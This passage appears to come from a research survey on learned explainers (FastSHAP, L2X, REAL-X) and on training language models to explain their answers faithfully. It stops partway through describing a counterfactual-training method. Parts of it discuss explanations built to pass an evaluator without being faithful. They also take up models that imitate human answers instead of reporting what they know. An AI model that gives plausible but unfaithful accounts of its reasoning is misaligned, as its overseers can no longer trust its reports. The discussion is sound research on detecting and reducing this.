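At these rates, the time FastSHAP saves makes up for its training time after about 1,500 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette. GradCAM, which derives importance from the network's gradients, needs no training and is fast enough for most purposes, so FastSHAP is preferable only if it is more accurate. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In deletion tests on CIFAR-10, removing the regions that FastSHAP ranked highest hurt the classifier's performance more than removing those GradCAM ranked highest. But a version of KernelSHAP that handled hidden regions in the same way as FastSHAP was better at finding regions that were enough by themselves for the classifier to make its prediction. It scored 0.86 and FastSHAP scored 0.78, so amortization seems to have reduced accuracy on that test.

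Newer explainers sometimes have to produce more explanations before the computation they save exceeds the computation used to train them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports that an image explainer breaks even after about 1,000 to 19,000 explanations, depending on the method it replaces. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,000 to 370,000 for models of physical systems, and remarks that few people outside industry need so many explanations before the model changes. A lender that updates *f* every quarter needs the explainer to break even again after each update.

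### Hidden fields and the population

Most prediction models can't run with fields missing, so *v* must fill them in. One option is a fixed baseline, such as the average income. Another is to draw values for the hidden fields at random from other applicants, but as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes, this breaks their relation to the visible fields. For example, a 22-year-old could be assigned 30 years in the same job. FastSHAP's default is a surrogate, a second network that receives only the visible fields and learns to reproduce *f*'s output for the full application. With enough data, the surrogate's output is the average of *f*'s outputs among applicants who share the visible values.

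All of these methods take their substitute values from data about some population, and the right scores depend on which one. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simple case. If *f* is linear and the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature 1 is

φ₁ = *a*(*x*₁ − μ₁)

where *a* is the feature's coefficient and μ₁ is its mean in the population. Suppose the estimated risk rises by 0.01 for each percentage point of debt ratio, and an applicant's ratio is 40%. If the average ratio among salaried applicants is 30%, the score is +0.10 and counts toward refusal. If the average among self-employed applicants is 45%, the score is −0.05 and counts toward approval. The model's output is the same in both cases. Whether an explainer fitted to salaried applicants is wrong about a self-employed one therefore depends partly on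 whom the lender means to compare them with, and the explanation ought to name that group.

Surrogates also pick up correlations. Suppose *f* ignores the postcode, but in the training population the postcode predicts the debt ratio, which *f* does use. The postcode then helps the surrogate predict *f*'s output, so it gets a nonzero score. Jethani and colleagues intend this, because they want scores to reflect the information that a field carries, whether or not the model uses it. But an auditor looking for discrimination could easily read such a score as proof that *f* uses the postcode. And if the correlation is absent among new applicants, the correct score for the postcode falls to zero, while a frozen surrogate still produces a nonzero one. Retraining the explainer on new applications would reproduce this error unless the lender also refitted the surrogate.

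### Selecting fields instead of scoring them

L2X, INVASE and REAL-X select a subset of fields. A selector network gives each field a probability of selection, and a predictor network tries to guess the output *y* from the selected fields. Training maximizes

average of [ log *q*(*y* given the selected fields of *x*) − λ × number of selected fields ]

where *q* is the predictor's probability and λ sets the penalty for each field. Yoon (2019), in *INVASE*, lets the number of selected fields vary between inputs. L2X fixes the number in advance. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, L2X trains its predictor to match the outputs of the model under explanation, so the information that leaks through its selections is that model's decision.

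The code described earlier, which selects "years at address" for refusals and "telephone type" for approvals, conveys only a yes or no. But twelve fields have 4,096 possible subsets, so the choice of subset can convey a risk estimate to three decimal places, even if the predictor ignores the contents of every field. Jethani and colleagues use this to extend their proof to uncertain outcomes.

Joint training can also hide a field that determines which rule applies. Suppose *f* scores salaried applicants by debt ratio and self-employed applicants by years of accounts. The selector can show the debt ratio for the first group and the years of accounts for the second, and the predictor can infer the type of employment from which field is visible. Selecting the type of employment as well would increase the penalty without adding information, so the explanations leave out a field that an auditor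 would need to compare the two groups.

*Learning to Explain* (2018), which introduced L2X, included a synthetic dataset with a switch of this kind and reported that L2X outperformed every other method tested on it. On similar data, Jethani and colleagues found that L2X selected the switching feature for only 24% to 62% of inputs, INVASE for 38% to 47%, and REAL-X for all of them. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and INVASE can also leak when the output depends only on the range a feature falls in, such as above or below zero.

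REAL-X prevents the code with the remedy described earlier. Its predictor trains on random masks that show each field half the time, so seeing only "years at address" no longer indicates a refusal. The tradeoff is that more of the features REAL-X selects are irrelevant, 3% to 11% on the synthetic data compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

EVAL-X, a separate evaluator also trained on random masks, tests for leakage by predicting the label from the features a selector chose. The table compares its accuracy on handwritten digits with that of each method's own predictor.

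| Selector | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so L2X's pixels contained almost nothing about the digit. On chest X-rays, where about half of the patients had an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75% to 54%. Two radiologists also ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had 3.57. The rankings are good evidence that REAL-X finds regions a doctor would want to see, but weaker evidence that the model relied on those regions.

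An explainer can also pass EVAL-X without being faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations built to encode the prediction by choosing the words most strongly associated with the predicted label. On movie reviews, ten such words gave EVAL-X an accuracy of 83.7%, high enough to escape detection. The chosen words do predict the label, so checking only whether they are informative does not reveal the encoding. Similarly, a loan explainer could cite missed payments whenever a refused applicant had any, regardless of what *f* had used.

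### Scores that make a close decision look clear

Leakage affects scoring methods too. FastSHAP and most similar methods compute separate scores for each possible output. Scores for "refuse" put the fields that favor refusal at the top and those that favor approval at the bottom, so a reader who looks only at the top few gets a one-sided account. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies", which lowers the chance, it may appear to be 80%.

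To measure leakage, one study scored features for the true outcome and then showed an evaluator only the top-ranked ones. On heart tracings, retinal photographs and discharge notes, many of the seven methods tested led the evaluator to rate the true outcome as more likely from part of the input than from all of it. Selection that doesn't leak the outcome can't do that on average. An imperfect evaluator could produce some of the excess, but methods that provably don't leak on average showed a smaller excess, which suggests that leakage caused most of it.

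Their remedy, FastSHAP-KL, changes what counts as a good subset:

*v*(*s*) = −KL( outputs given all fields ‖ outputs given the fields in *s* )

A subset now gets a high value for reproducing all the output probabilities, including the 45% chance that the patient will not return. Each input gets one set of scores instead of one per output.

A lender doesn't know who will repay, so it would explain the decision that *f* predicts. This prevents leakage of the true outcome, but the scores can still make the predicted decision look too certain. The remedy, FastSHAP-KL, helped less consistently with explanations of predicted decisions. Its average log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) was −1.40 on retinal photographs, against −1.85 for FastSHAP. On discharge notes it was slightly worse, at −0.634 against −0.627. REAL-X did best on heart tracings but failed to train on the notes with any of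 the five settings the researchers tried.

### A direct test on new text

Shapley values are harder to estimate for text because every word is a feature. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on a BERT model that classifies Yelp reviews by sentiment. With 200 random subsets per review, two runs had an average rank correlation of 0.16 and shared about one of their top five words. With 8,000 subsets, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took two minutes.

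They therefore trained an amortized explainer on scores from a slower, more stable method, which reveals the words in 25 random orders and takes about three minutes per review. The explainer is another BERT network, which predicts these scores from the text alone in under 50 milliseconds. About 5,000 reviews were enough for good performance, but scoring them at three minutes each takes more than ten days on one processor. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the slow method on Yelp and on MNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

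| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Amortized explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Slow method, run again | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last row is a practical ceiling, since the slow method's own results vary somewhat between runs. FastSHAP performed poorly partly because memory limits allowed only 32 subsets per text in training.

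Yang and colleagues then applied the Yelp model and its explainer, without retraining either, to single sentences from movie reviews. The explainer's correlation with the slow method was about 0.50, against 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 subsets, and it was more than 90 times faster. They conclude that the explainer transfers to new domains. Its scores did remain useful, but its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 0.37 on Yelp to 0.04. The explainer did worse than it had on Yelp, while KernelSHAP did nearly twice as well with half as many subsets, probably because short texts are easier to sample. Yang and colleagues advise against relying on explanations of out-of-domain predictions without checking them.

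Their other out-of-domain test is less direct. They took a model trained on MNLI and applied it to MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. A calibrator, a small additional model, used the explanation scores to adjust the predictions to the new task. Accuracy was 68.0% with the amortized scores, 67.4% with KernelSHAP's, and 67.3% with constant scores that contained no explanation.

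This test measures whether the scores help another model, the calibrator, get answers right. The scores could do that by marking generally informative words, even ones the original model ignored. On MNLI, KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets was also much closer to the Shapley values than the amortized explainer was (0.60 against 0.42), yet it helped the calibrator less. Either the amortized explainer was the more faithful of the two on the new data, or the test doesn't track faithfulness. The second seems more likely, because the best scores improved the calibrator's results by only 0.7 points over using no scores.

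Direct tests on shifted data are still rare, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Stiller and colleagues trained one explainer to work on measurement grids of different sizes. For a fluid equation, the explainer's scores correlated with near-exact scores at 0.995 on a 64-point grid and 0.900 on a 1,024-point grid. This shift is mild because the physics stays the same and the training method uses several grid sizes.

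Other recent explainers are meant for datasets they were not trained on. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds Shapley-style scores into a model that makes predictions across many tables. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) is trained on synthetic data and estimates scores for a new dataset without querying the prediction model. It performs about as well as simple explainers fitted to between two and ten real Shapley explanations. Its stated aim is to be "true to the data" rather than to the model. That makes it a poor tool for a lender's auditor, because if two fields are correlated, only querying *f* can show which one *f* uses.

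### Spending more computation on doubtful cases

An explainer that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong about particular inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shows an amortized explanation of why a model judged a pizza review negative. The explanation missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than". The paper's method tries to detect such cases and compute better scores for them.

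They propose two ways to detect a doubtful explanation. One is to train the explainer 20 times from different random starting points and measure how much the resulting scores vary. The other is to train a further network to predict the explainer's error on each input. The user then chooses what share of inputs should keep the quick explanation, and a threshold on the uncertainty measure separates them from the rest. Inputs above the threshold get a mixture:

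final scores = λ × quick scores + (1 − λ) × scores from fresh sampling

The method fits λ separately for groups of inputs with similar uncertainty. Mixing helps because a small amount of sampling can be less accurate than the explainer. On two of the four datasets, replacing the doubtful explanations with sampled ones increased the average error, while mixing the two reduced it.

The table gives the mean squared error of the quick explanations when the method keeps the half it rates as most reliable. The last column is calculated from the other two.

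| Dataset | Kept half | All inputs | Flagged half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| News (article popularity) | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.057 |

On Adult and Toxigen, the flagged explanations were about eight times as bad as the others, but on News they were barely worse. The extra computation helped most where the explainer was worst. When 20% of Yelp reviews received the mixture, the worst 4% of explanations agreed with the accurate scores better than the worst 10% had before.

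Monteiro Paes and colleagues set and tested the threshold on data from the same source, so their results don't show that the method would flag errors in a new population. If the lender sets its threshold on salaried applicants, an explanation for a self-employed applicant could pass despite a large error. The network that predicts errors is especially vulnerable because it learned from the same applications as the explainer. Disagreement between 20 explainers is a more promising signal, since networks with different starting points often diverge where they had little data. However, they can also make the same mistake.

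For a model with a dozen fields, the lender can check the explainer's scores against exact Shapley values. Computing these for 200 self-employed applicants takes about 820,000 evaluations of *v*, which is feasible for a small tabular model. The lender would first have to refit the surrogate to the new applicants. Otherwise, the "exact" values would reflect the same outdated correlations as the explainer's scores, and the two could agree while both were wrong.

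## Explainers trained on human-written explanations

Developers have often trained free-text explainers on explanations that people wrote, because no formula defines the right free-text explanation the way one defines Shapley values. Each training example consists of an input, the correct answer, and a person's explanation of why that answer is correct.

### From a list of reasons to free text

In *TED*, Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019) compare this training to how a supervisor teaches a new loan officer, by showing past applications with the decision and reason for each. Their method combines each decision and its reason into a single class, such as "refuse: too much existing debt", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the class. A decoding step then splits the predicted class back into a decision and a reason. Because the classifier can only choose from the supplied reasons,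 an auditor can read every reason the lender might give before the system is used.

Codella and colleagues ran one of their two tests on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. The data had no explanations, so they generated them from two rules about credit history and changed the repayment labels to match the rules. The rules had predicted the real outcomes with only 72% accuracy, so the relabeled data was much less noisy than real lending data. The classifier gave the right explanation 99.4% of the time, and adding explanations to the training data raised the accuracy of its decisions from 99.2% to 99.6%. They acknowledge that these figures may be artificially high.

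The 99.4% figure measures agreement with the supplied reasons, and TED's stated aim is to replicate an expert's reasoning rather than probe the model's. If postcode predicts debt in the training data, the classifier could use the postcode to predict "refuse: too much existing debt" and still match the expert.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) moved from a fixed list to free text. The researchers paid 6,325 online workers to explain the answers in SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The answer is "contradiction", and the worker explained that a person holding a stick is using their hands.

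Their main model predicts the label and then generates an explanation for it. Training minimizes

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

where the explanation loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the worker's words, and α was 0.6. Learning to explain cost almost no accuracy (83.96%, against 84.01% without explanations). But when the researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, only 35% of those with a correct label had a correct explanation.

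Two years later, in *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) got much better explanations from T5, a language model pretrained on a large amount of web text. They put the word "explain" before the input and added the human explanation to the target output, so the model learned to produce text such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Raters judged that 90% of the e-SNLI explanations from the largest version, which had 11 billion parameters, supported the predicted label, compared with 78% of the workers' own explanations.

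### The loss rewards a person's reasons

The explanation loss falls when the model gives more probability to what a person wrote. If *f* rejects an application because of the postcode, but the loan officer wrote "too much existing debt", training penalizes the faithful explanation, which would cite the postcode, and rewards the officer's. Human explanations are a good target for faithfulness only to the extent that the model's predictions depend on the same factors as people's decisions.

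On e-SNLI, WT5's explanations shared more wording with the workers' explanations than one worker's did with those of other workers. Narang and colleagues measured this overlap using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, and WT5 scored 33.7 while the worker scored 22.5. They think WT5 learned spurious characteristics of the explanations in each dataset, and they don't conclude that it explains better than people do.

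Some of the human-written explanations were poor. One question in CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions, asks what people fill with ink. A worker justified the answer "printer" by writing "health complications". Raters accepted 16% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 30% of WT5's. They saw only the input, the predicted label and the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Narang and colleagues warn that WT5 could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer.

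### Pipelines and joint models

Camburu and colleagues also built a pipeline in which one network writes an explanation and another predicts the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%, but the share of correct explanations rose from 35% to 64%. Part of the improvement came from an attention mechanism, since only 50% of explanations were correct in a pipeline without one.

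Researchers sometimes call pipelines faithful by construction because the answer depends only on the explanation. This guarantees that the label network used the explanation, but it doesn't show why the explaining network wrote it. In e-SNLI, the wording often gives away the label. For instance, workers tended to write that one thing "doesn't mean" another when neither implication nor contradiction held. A classifier that read only the human explanations predicted the label with 96.8% accuracy. The explaining network could therefore choose a label because of an irrelevant cue and pass it on through its phrasing, much as L2X passed on a digit's identity through the position of a pixel.

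An explanation can also be correct without determining the answer. "A woman is a person" explains why "a woman is in the park" implies "a person is in the park", but it explains equally well why the same sentence contradicts "there is no person in the park". A label network that receives only the explanation can't reliably choose between entailment and contradiction.

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) compares pipelines with joint models, which output the label and explanation together. The joint models' explanations were better at indicating the correct label. The pipeline performed well on e-SNLI, where more than half a million training examples share three labels, but not on CoS-E, where the possible answers change with every question. This comparison measures explanation quality, however, and a joint model lacks even the pipeline's limited guarantee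 that the answer depends on the explanation.

### Adding faithfulness to the loss

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, keep the human explanations but add a reward for faithfulness. Their model reads a document, predicts an answer and selects the sentences that support it. Because the explanation is part of the input, the training procedure can run the model again on only the selected sentences, and then on only the unselected ones. The reward is

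(answers unchanged with selected sentences) − (answers unchanged with unselected sentences) − |share selected − λ|

where λ is the desired share of sentences in the explanation. The table gives the percentage of test answers that stayed the same. A faithful explanation should score high in the "selected only" columns and low in the "unselected only" columns.

| Dataset | Selected only, no reward | Selected only, with reward | Unselected only, no reward | Unselected only, with reward |
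|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 85.1 | 97.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 |
| MultiRC (reading questions) | 81.7 | 82.3 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Movie reviews | 94.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 | 91.3 |

On FEVER, the selected sentences became almost always enough to reproduce the answer. But the model still gave the same answer 83.6% of the time without them. Some of these cases may be harmless, because documents may repeat the evidence. The model also relied heavily on the wording of the claim it was checking, which an explanation made of sentences from the document can't show. Without the document, it was right 75.7% of the time before the researchers added the reward and 73.9% after, compared with about 89% with the document.

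Atanasova and colleagues also tried the faithfulness reward without human explanations. Agreement with the sentences people had marked in FEVER was then 51.6 out of 100, compared with 93.9 for the model trained on human explanations. The researchers conclude that models need human explanations to learn to answer for the right reasons. That may be so, but low agreement isn't evidence of unfaithfulness. If the model was judging claims by their wording, a faithful explanation should look different from a person's.

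### Checking whether the text supports the answer

Researchers can also check whether a free-text explanation at least supports the model's answer. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, had language models judge whether online reviews were genuine and explain each judgment. In their example, GPT-4 cites a review's very positive language as evidence both that the review is genuine and that it is fake, so that language can't explain why the model chose one answer over the other.

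For a question *q*, an answer *a* and an explanation *e*, their score is

log [ *p*(*a* given *q* and *e*) ÷ *p*(not *a* given *q* and *e*) ] − log [ *p*(*a* given *q*) ÷ *p*(not *a* given *q*) ]

They call this consistency, though Dasgupta and colleagues define that term differently. Suppose a loan model gives refusal a probability of 0.80, and this rises to 0.90 when the model also receives the explanation as input. The odds of refusal go from 4 to 9, so the score is log 9 − log 4 = 0.81. If the probability instead falls to 0.70, the score is −0.54, meaning the explanation makes the answer it is meant to justify less likely.

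Scores were negative for 62% of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75% from Llama-2 and 86% from Mistral. These rates may be somewhat too high because the researchers had fine-tuned the models to answer from the review alone. Adding an explanation made the prompt unfamiliar, which could have lowered the models' confidence regardless of the explanation's content.

Zhao and Daumé then used the score for training. They sampled 80 explanations for each review, paired some of the highest-scoring with some of the lowest-scoring, and trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6, although Mistral's remained below zero.

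To test whether faithfulness had also improved, they trained "student" models on 10 or 20 of the original model's predictions and explanations. The students then predicted the original model's answers on new reviews, without seeing explanations. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What the student learned from | Yi-1.5, hotel reviews | Yi-1.5, product reviews | Llama-2, product reviews |
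|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 63.0 | 67.8 | 88.6 |
| Plus ordinary explanations | 66.0 | 75.5 | 89.2 |
| Plus explanations trained for consistency | 70.9 | 85.2 | 91.6 |

Across all models and both datasets, consistency training improved on ordinary explanations by 1.5 to 9.7 points. This is evidence of better faithfulness, but the gain could have another cause. The original models were right about nearly all the reviews, so a student could predict their answers by learning to spot fake reviews. An explanation that gave good general advice about fake reviews would help the student do this, even if the original model had used other clues.

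The consistency score can also reward a sentence that explains nothing, such as "this review is fake" for the answer "fake". *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) addresses explanations that give away the label. Its method trains a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone and identifies the words that model relies on. It then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer and trains an evaluator on all the versions, penalizing it for relying on the differences between them. The final score is how much the explanation raises the evaluator's log-probability for the correct answer.

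The researchers tested this on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. People had supplied relevant facts for each question, for example that people can ride horses.

| Explanation | RORA score | Score without the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Relevant facts, then the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| The question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 |
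| The answer only | 0.038 | 0.673 |

RORA gives little credit for repeating the answer, and its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with people's ratings of individual explanations, compared with 0.05 for REV, an earlier method. However, RORA measures the quality of explanations rather than their faithfulness. GPT-4's explanations scored 0.283, but GPT-4 had been given the correct answers with the questions and hadn't necessarily reached them itself. To assess faithfulness, the lender would at least have to score how well an explanation supports *f*'s own decision, and even then a well-argued reason that *f* never used could score well.

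### What happens on new kinds of text

Camburu and colleagues ran an early test of whether learned explanations transfer by applying their model, without retraining, to SICK-E and MNLI, two other datasets with the same task. SICK-E draws partly on image captions, as SNLI does, while MNLI covers many kinds of written and spoken English. The last column counts only pairs the model labeled correctly.

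| Dataset | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training source) | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| SICK-E | 53.5% | 30.6% |
| MNLI | 57.2% | 1.9% |

The model predicted labels slightly better on MNLI than on SICK-E, but its explanations on MNLI were mostly nonsense or off-topic. The explanation figures come from only 100 graded examples per dataset, but the difference in explanation quality is far too large to be chance. A lender that monitored only the accuracy of *f*'s decisions would miss this kind of failure.

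WT5 did far better on MNLI, where raters accepted 82% of its explanations. It was a much larger model, and it had trained on MNLI's sentence pairs and labels, though not on any explanations for them. A lender would be in a similar position if it knew which self-employed applicants had repaid but had written explanations only for salaried ones. The result suggests that a capable model can give plausible explanations on a new population if it has learned the prediction task there.

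Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested transfer to new datasets without training on them. They trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B, an open language model, on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose explanations came from GPT-3. Training sets ranged from one example per label to the full dataset. Of the 19 test datasets, nine contained sentence pairs, six were for fact-checking, and four required the model to find false statements in machine-written summaries.

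For most of the comparisons, another language model scored how acceptable each explanation was. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, the highest among four automatic judges. The table shows the two models the researchers selected as best overall. "Label F1" is the average of the F1 scores for the different labels.

| Task | T5, full e-SNLI: label F1 | Explanation score | OLMo, 128 e-FEVER examples per label: label F1 | Explanation score |
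|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 58.4 | 44.4 | 61.0 | 36.6 |
| Fact-checking | 55.6 | 28.9 | 64.2 | 27.6 |
| Summary checking | 52.8 | 19.6 | 66.8 | 22.1 |

OLMo's label scores rose from the top row to the bottom while its explanation scores fell. The label scores aren't strictly comparable, because summary checking has only two possible labels and some of the other datasets have three. The automatic judge was trained on explanations of SNLI pairs, so it may have scored explanations of unfamiliar text too low. But human raters also gave the lowest scores to explanations for summary checking, which suggests the decline in explanation quality is real. The summaries' source documents are hundreds of words long, while most of the sentence pairs have about a dozen words.

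The human study covered 1,560 explanations from 13 models on three datasets, with three raters for each explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, twelve of the models scored between 0.59 and 0.68. Training on more explanations didn't reliably help. T5 scored 0.68 both with 64 well-chosen e-SNLI examples per label and with the whole dataset. OLMo scored 0.64 with 128 examples per label but only 0.41 with the whole dataset, perhaps because so much training on one kind of text weakened its more general skills.

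Yang and colleagues also report that models that predicted labels more accurately gave better explanations. Part of this relationship comes from their method, because the automatic judge compared every explanation with the correct label, so an explanation of a wrong answer would usually score badly. The human study included only correct predictions, which avoided this problem. Both evaluations measured the quality of the explanations rather than their faithfulness.

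### Do models adopt the reasons they learn to write?

Imitated explanations could still become faithful if learning to write human reasons led models to base their answers on those reasons. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested something close to this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. They trained six models with and without human explanations and compared them on test questions where shortcuts give the wrong answer. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping" and "nobody" are strongly associated with contradiction, so a model can get many answers right without understanding the sentences.

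Explanations tended to help when training data was scarce. With 1,000 training examples, they raised the accuracy of BART-large, a model with 400 million parameters, by 2.0 points on the hard questions. Explanations shuffled between examples lowered it by 2.5 points, so the benefit came from their content. But with more data, explanations often made models more dependent on shortcuts. They lowered the accuracy of the smaller BART-base on the hard questions by 4.5 points with 10,000 examples and by 2.8 points with 100,000.

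The type of explanation also mattered. On commonsense questions, training BART-large on explanations of why the right answer is right raised its overall accuracy by 2.2 points, while training it on explanations of why the other choices are wrong lowered accuracy by 4.1 points.

The study measured accuracy and reliance on shortcuts, not whether any particular explanation was faithful. Still, it gives little reason to expect that training a model to imitate human explanations will make its own explanations faithful. If a model learns to write about people and sticks while its predictions rely more on the word "nobody", its explanations have become less faithful. Larger models in the same family generally gained more from explanations, and the largest in the study had only 774 million parameters, so the results may not hold for current models.

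### Questions that people cannot check

There is a broader argument about training models to answer questions in words. It concerns what a model knows about the world, and not specifically the reasons for its decisions. Suppose a model trades shares and buys stock in a company because it expects a merger. Its developers would like it to tell them about the merger when they ask. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

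1. The developers train the model on questions that people can answer reliably.
2. Two different policies fit this training data. An honest answerer puts what the model knows into words, while an imitator predicts what a person would answer.
3. The two policies give different answers when the model knows something that people don't.
4. Good performance on questions that people can check therefore doesn't show which policy the model has learned.

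If the human answers contain predictable errors, the imitator gets a lower loss than the honest answerer by reproducing them. A model that already has to predict people's behavior can also reuse that ability to imitate their answers, whereas answering honestly may require a new way of translating its knowledge into human terms. Optimists reply that "answer as well as you can" is a simple and natural policy for a capable model to learn. Developers could remove some of the reward for copying errors by penalizing only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, but imitation and honest answering would both still fit the data.

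Explanations of decisions are a harder case than the argument assumes. A loan officer can check whether an applicant's debts are high, but not whether *f* refused the application because of them. The second premise then fails, because a faithful explainer has a higher loss than an imitator whenever *f*'s reasons differ from the officer's. WT5 closely fits the quirks of human explanations, which also supports the point about errors.

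The tests on new kinds of text can't show whether models learn to imitate human explanations or to report their own reasons, because explanations are scored by whether people find them acceptable. A skilled imitator would do well on all 19 datasets. An honest explainer might do badly if the model's real reasons were bad. The nonsensical explanations that Camburu and colleagues found on MNLI fit neither policy. Their model had apparently not learned either one well enough to apply it to new text.

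Better evidence comes from cases where researchers know what changed the answer. GPT-4o's explanations in the bake-sale question look like imitation, because they gave a reason a person might give and left out the men's wealth. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' own explanations had a small advantage over borrowed ones, which is hard to explain if models only imitate people. Developers train such models on much more than human explanations, so neither result isolates the effect of imitation.

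Training can favor the honest policy only if it includes examples where the true answer differs from the one a human would give. People can't write such examples about a model's reasons, but researchers can produce them by changing an input and recording whether the model's answer changes.

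## Language models trained to say what would change their answers

Researchers can edit an input, record whether the model's answer changes, and then train the model to report the result. If deleting the postcode turns *f*'s refusal into an approval, they train the model to say that the postcode changed the decision.

Such examples cover only the edits someone made, and they describe the model as it was when researchers recorded its answers. Both limits matter when the applicants or the model change.

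### Naming the word that mattered

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, train models to name the one word that mattered most to an answer. Their example is the sentence "I hate waking up early", which a model labels negative. To find the target, they replace each word *w* in turn with the marker REDACTED and compute

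influence(*w*) = *p*(*ŷ* given *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* given *x* with *w* redacted)

where *ŷ* is the model's original answer. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.95 for the full sentence, 0.55 without "hate" and 0.93 without "early". The influences are then 0.40 and 0.02, and "hate" becomes the target.

The three styles of explanation all use the same word. The model can name the word, repeat the sentence with the word redacted, or replace the word so that the answer flips ("I love waking up early"). Each training run mixed 50,000 such explanations with 10,000 examples from the model's original instruction training, so that the model would keep its other skills. The runs used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

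An explanation passes the test if the edit it implies changes the model's answer in a new session. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed before and after training Tulu-2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model.

| Style | Tweets (sentiment) | SNLI (sentence pairs) | News (topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redact the word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
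| Replace the word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across this model and a smaller one. The table shows two of the three drops. In the third, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse at naming the word that decided a news topic (24.8 to 19.9). Training on the correct classifications instead of explanations often raised scores by less than a point or lowered them, so the gains came from the explanations.

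The percentages are low partly because one word seldom decides an answer. On tweets, even the 13B model's training targets passed the test only 30% of the time. Tweets have two possible labels, so redacting the word that lowers the answer's probability most will flip the answer if redacting any single word can. The trained model's 25.5% is therefore fairly close to the highest score possible from redacting one word.

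Training also changed the answers the models were meant to explain. The 13B model classified 81.5% of headlines correctly before it learned to name words for news topics, and 59.7% afterward. Doi and colleagues consider the remaining accuracy sufficient for their test. But if training made the model less sure of its answers, removing almost any word might change them, which would raise the score without better explanations. Removing randomly chosen words for comparison would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

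Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. Learning to name words in tweets raised the 13B model's score by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news, roughly half the gain from training on those tasks directly. The other two styles, redacting and replacing words, didn't transfer reliably between tasks. But within the tweet data, a model trained only to name words also got better at both.

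The models may have learned a trick, such as always naming an emotional word. Doi and colleagues reply that the tweet-trained model named words like "Iraq" and "Google" when it explained news topics. That model wasn't always naming emotional words, then, but a person would name "Iraq" and "Google" too, so these explanations don't show that the model was reporting its own reasons.

### Rewarding explanations that a simulator can use

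A single word can't express most reasons. Researchers can instead let the model write freely and reward it when the explanation helps a simulator predict its answer to an edited input. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this for the reasoning that a model writes before answering. They plant a cue in a two-option question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors option A, and use the question without the cue as the counterfactual. Each round of training has four steps:

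1. The model answers both versions of the question.
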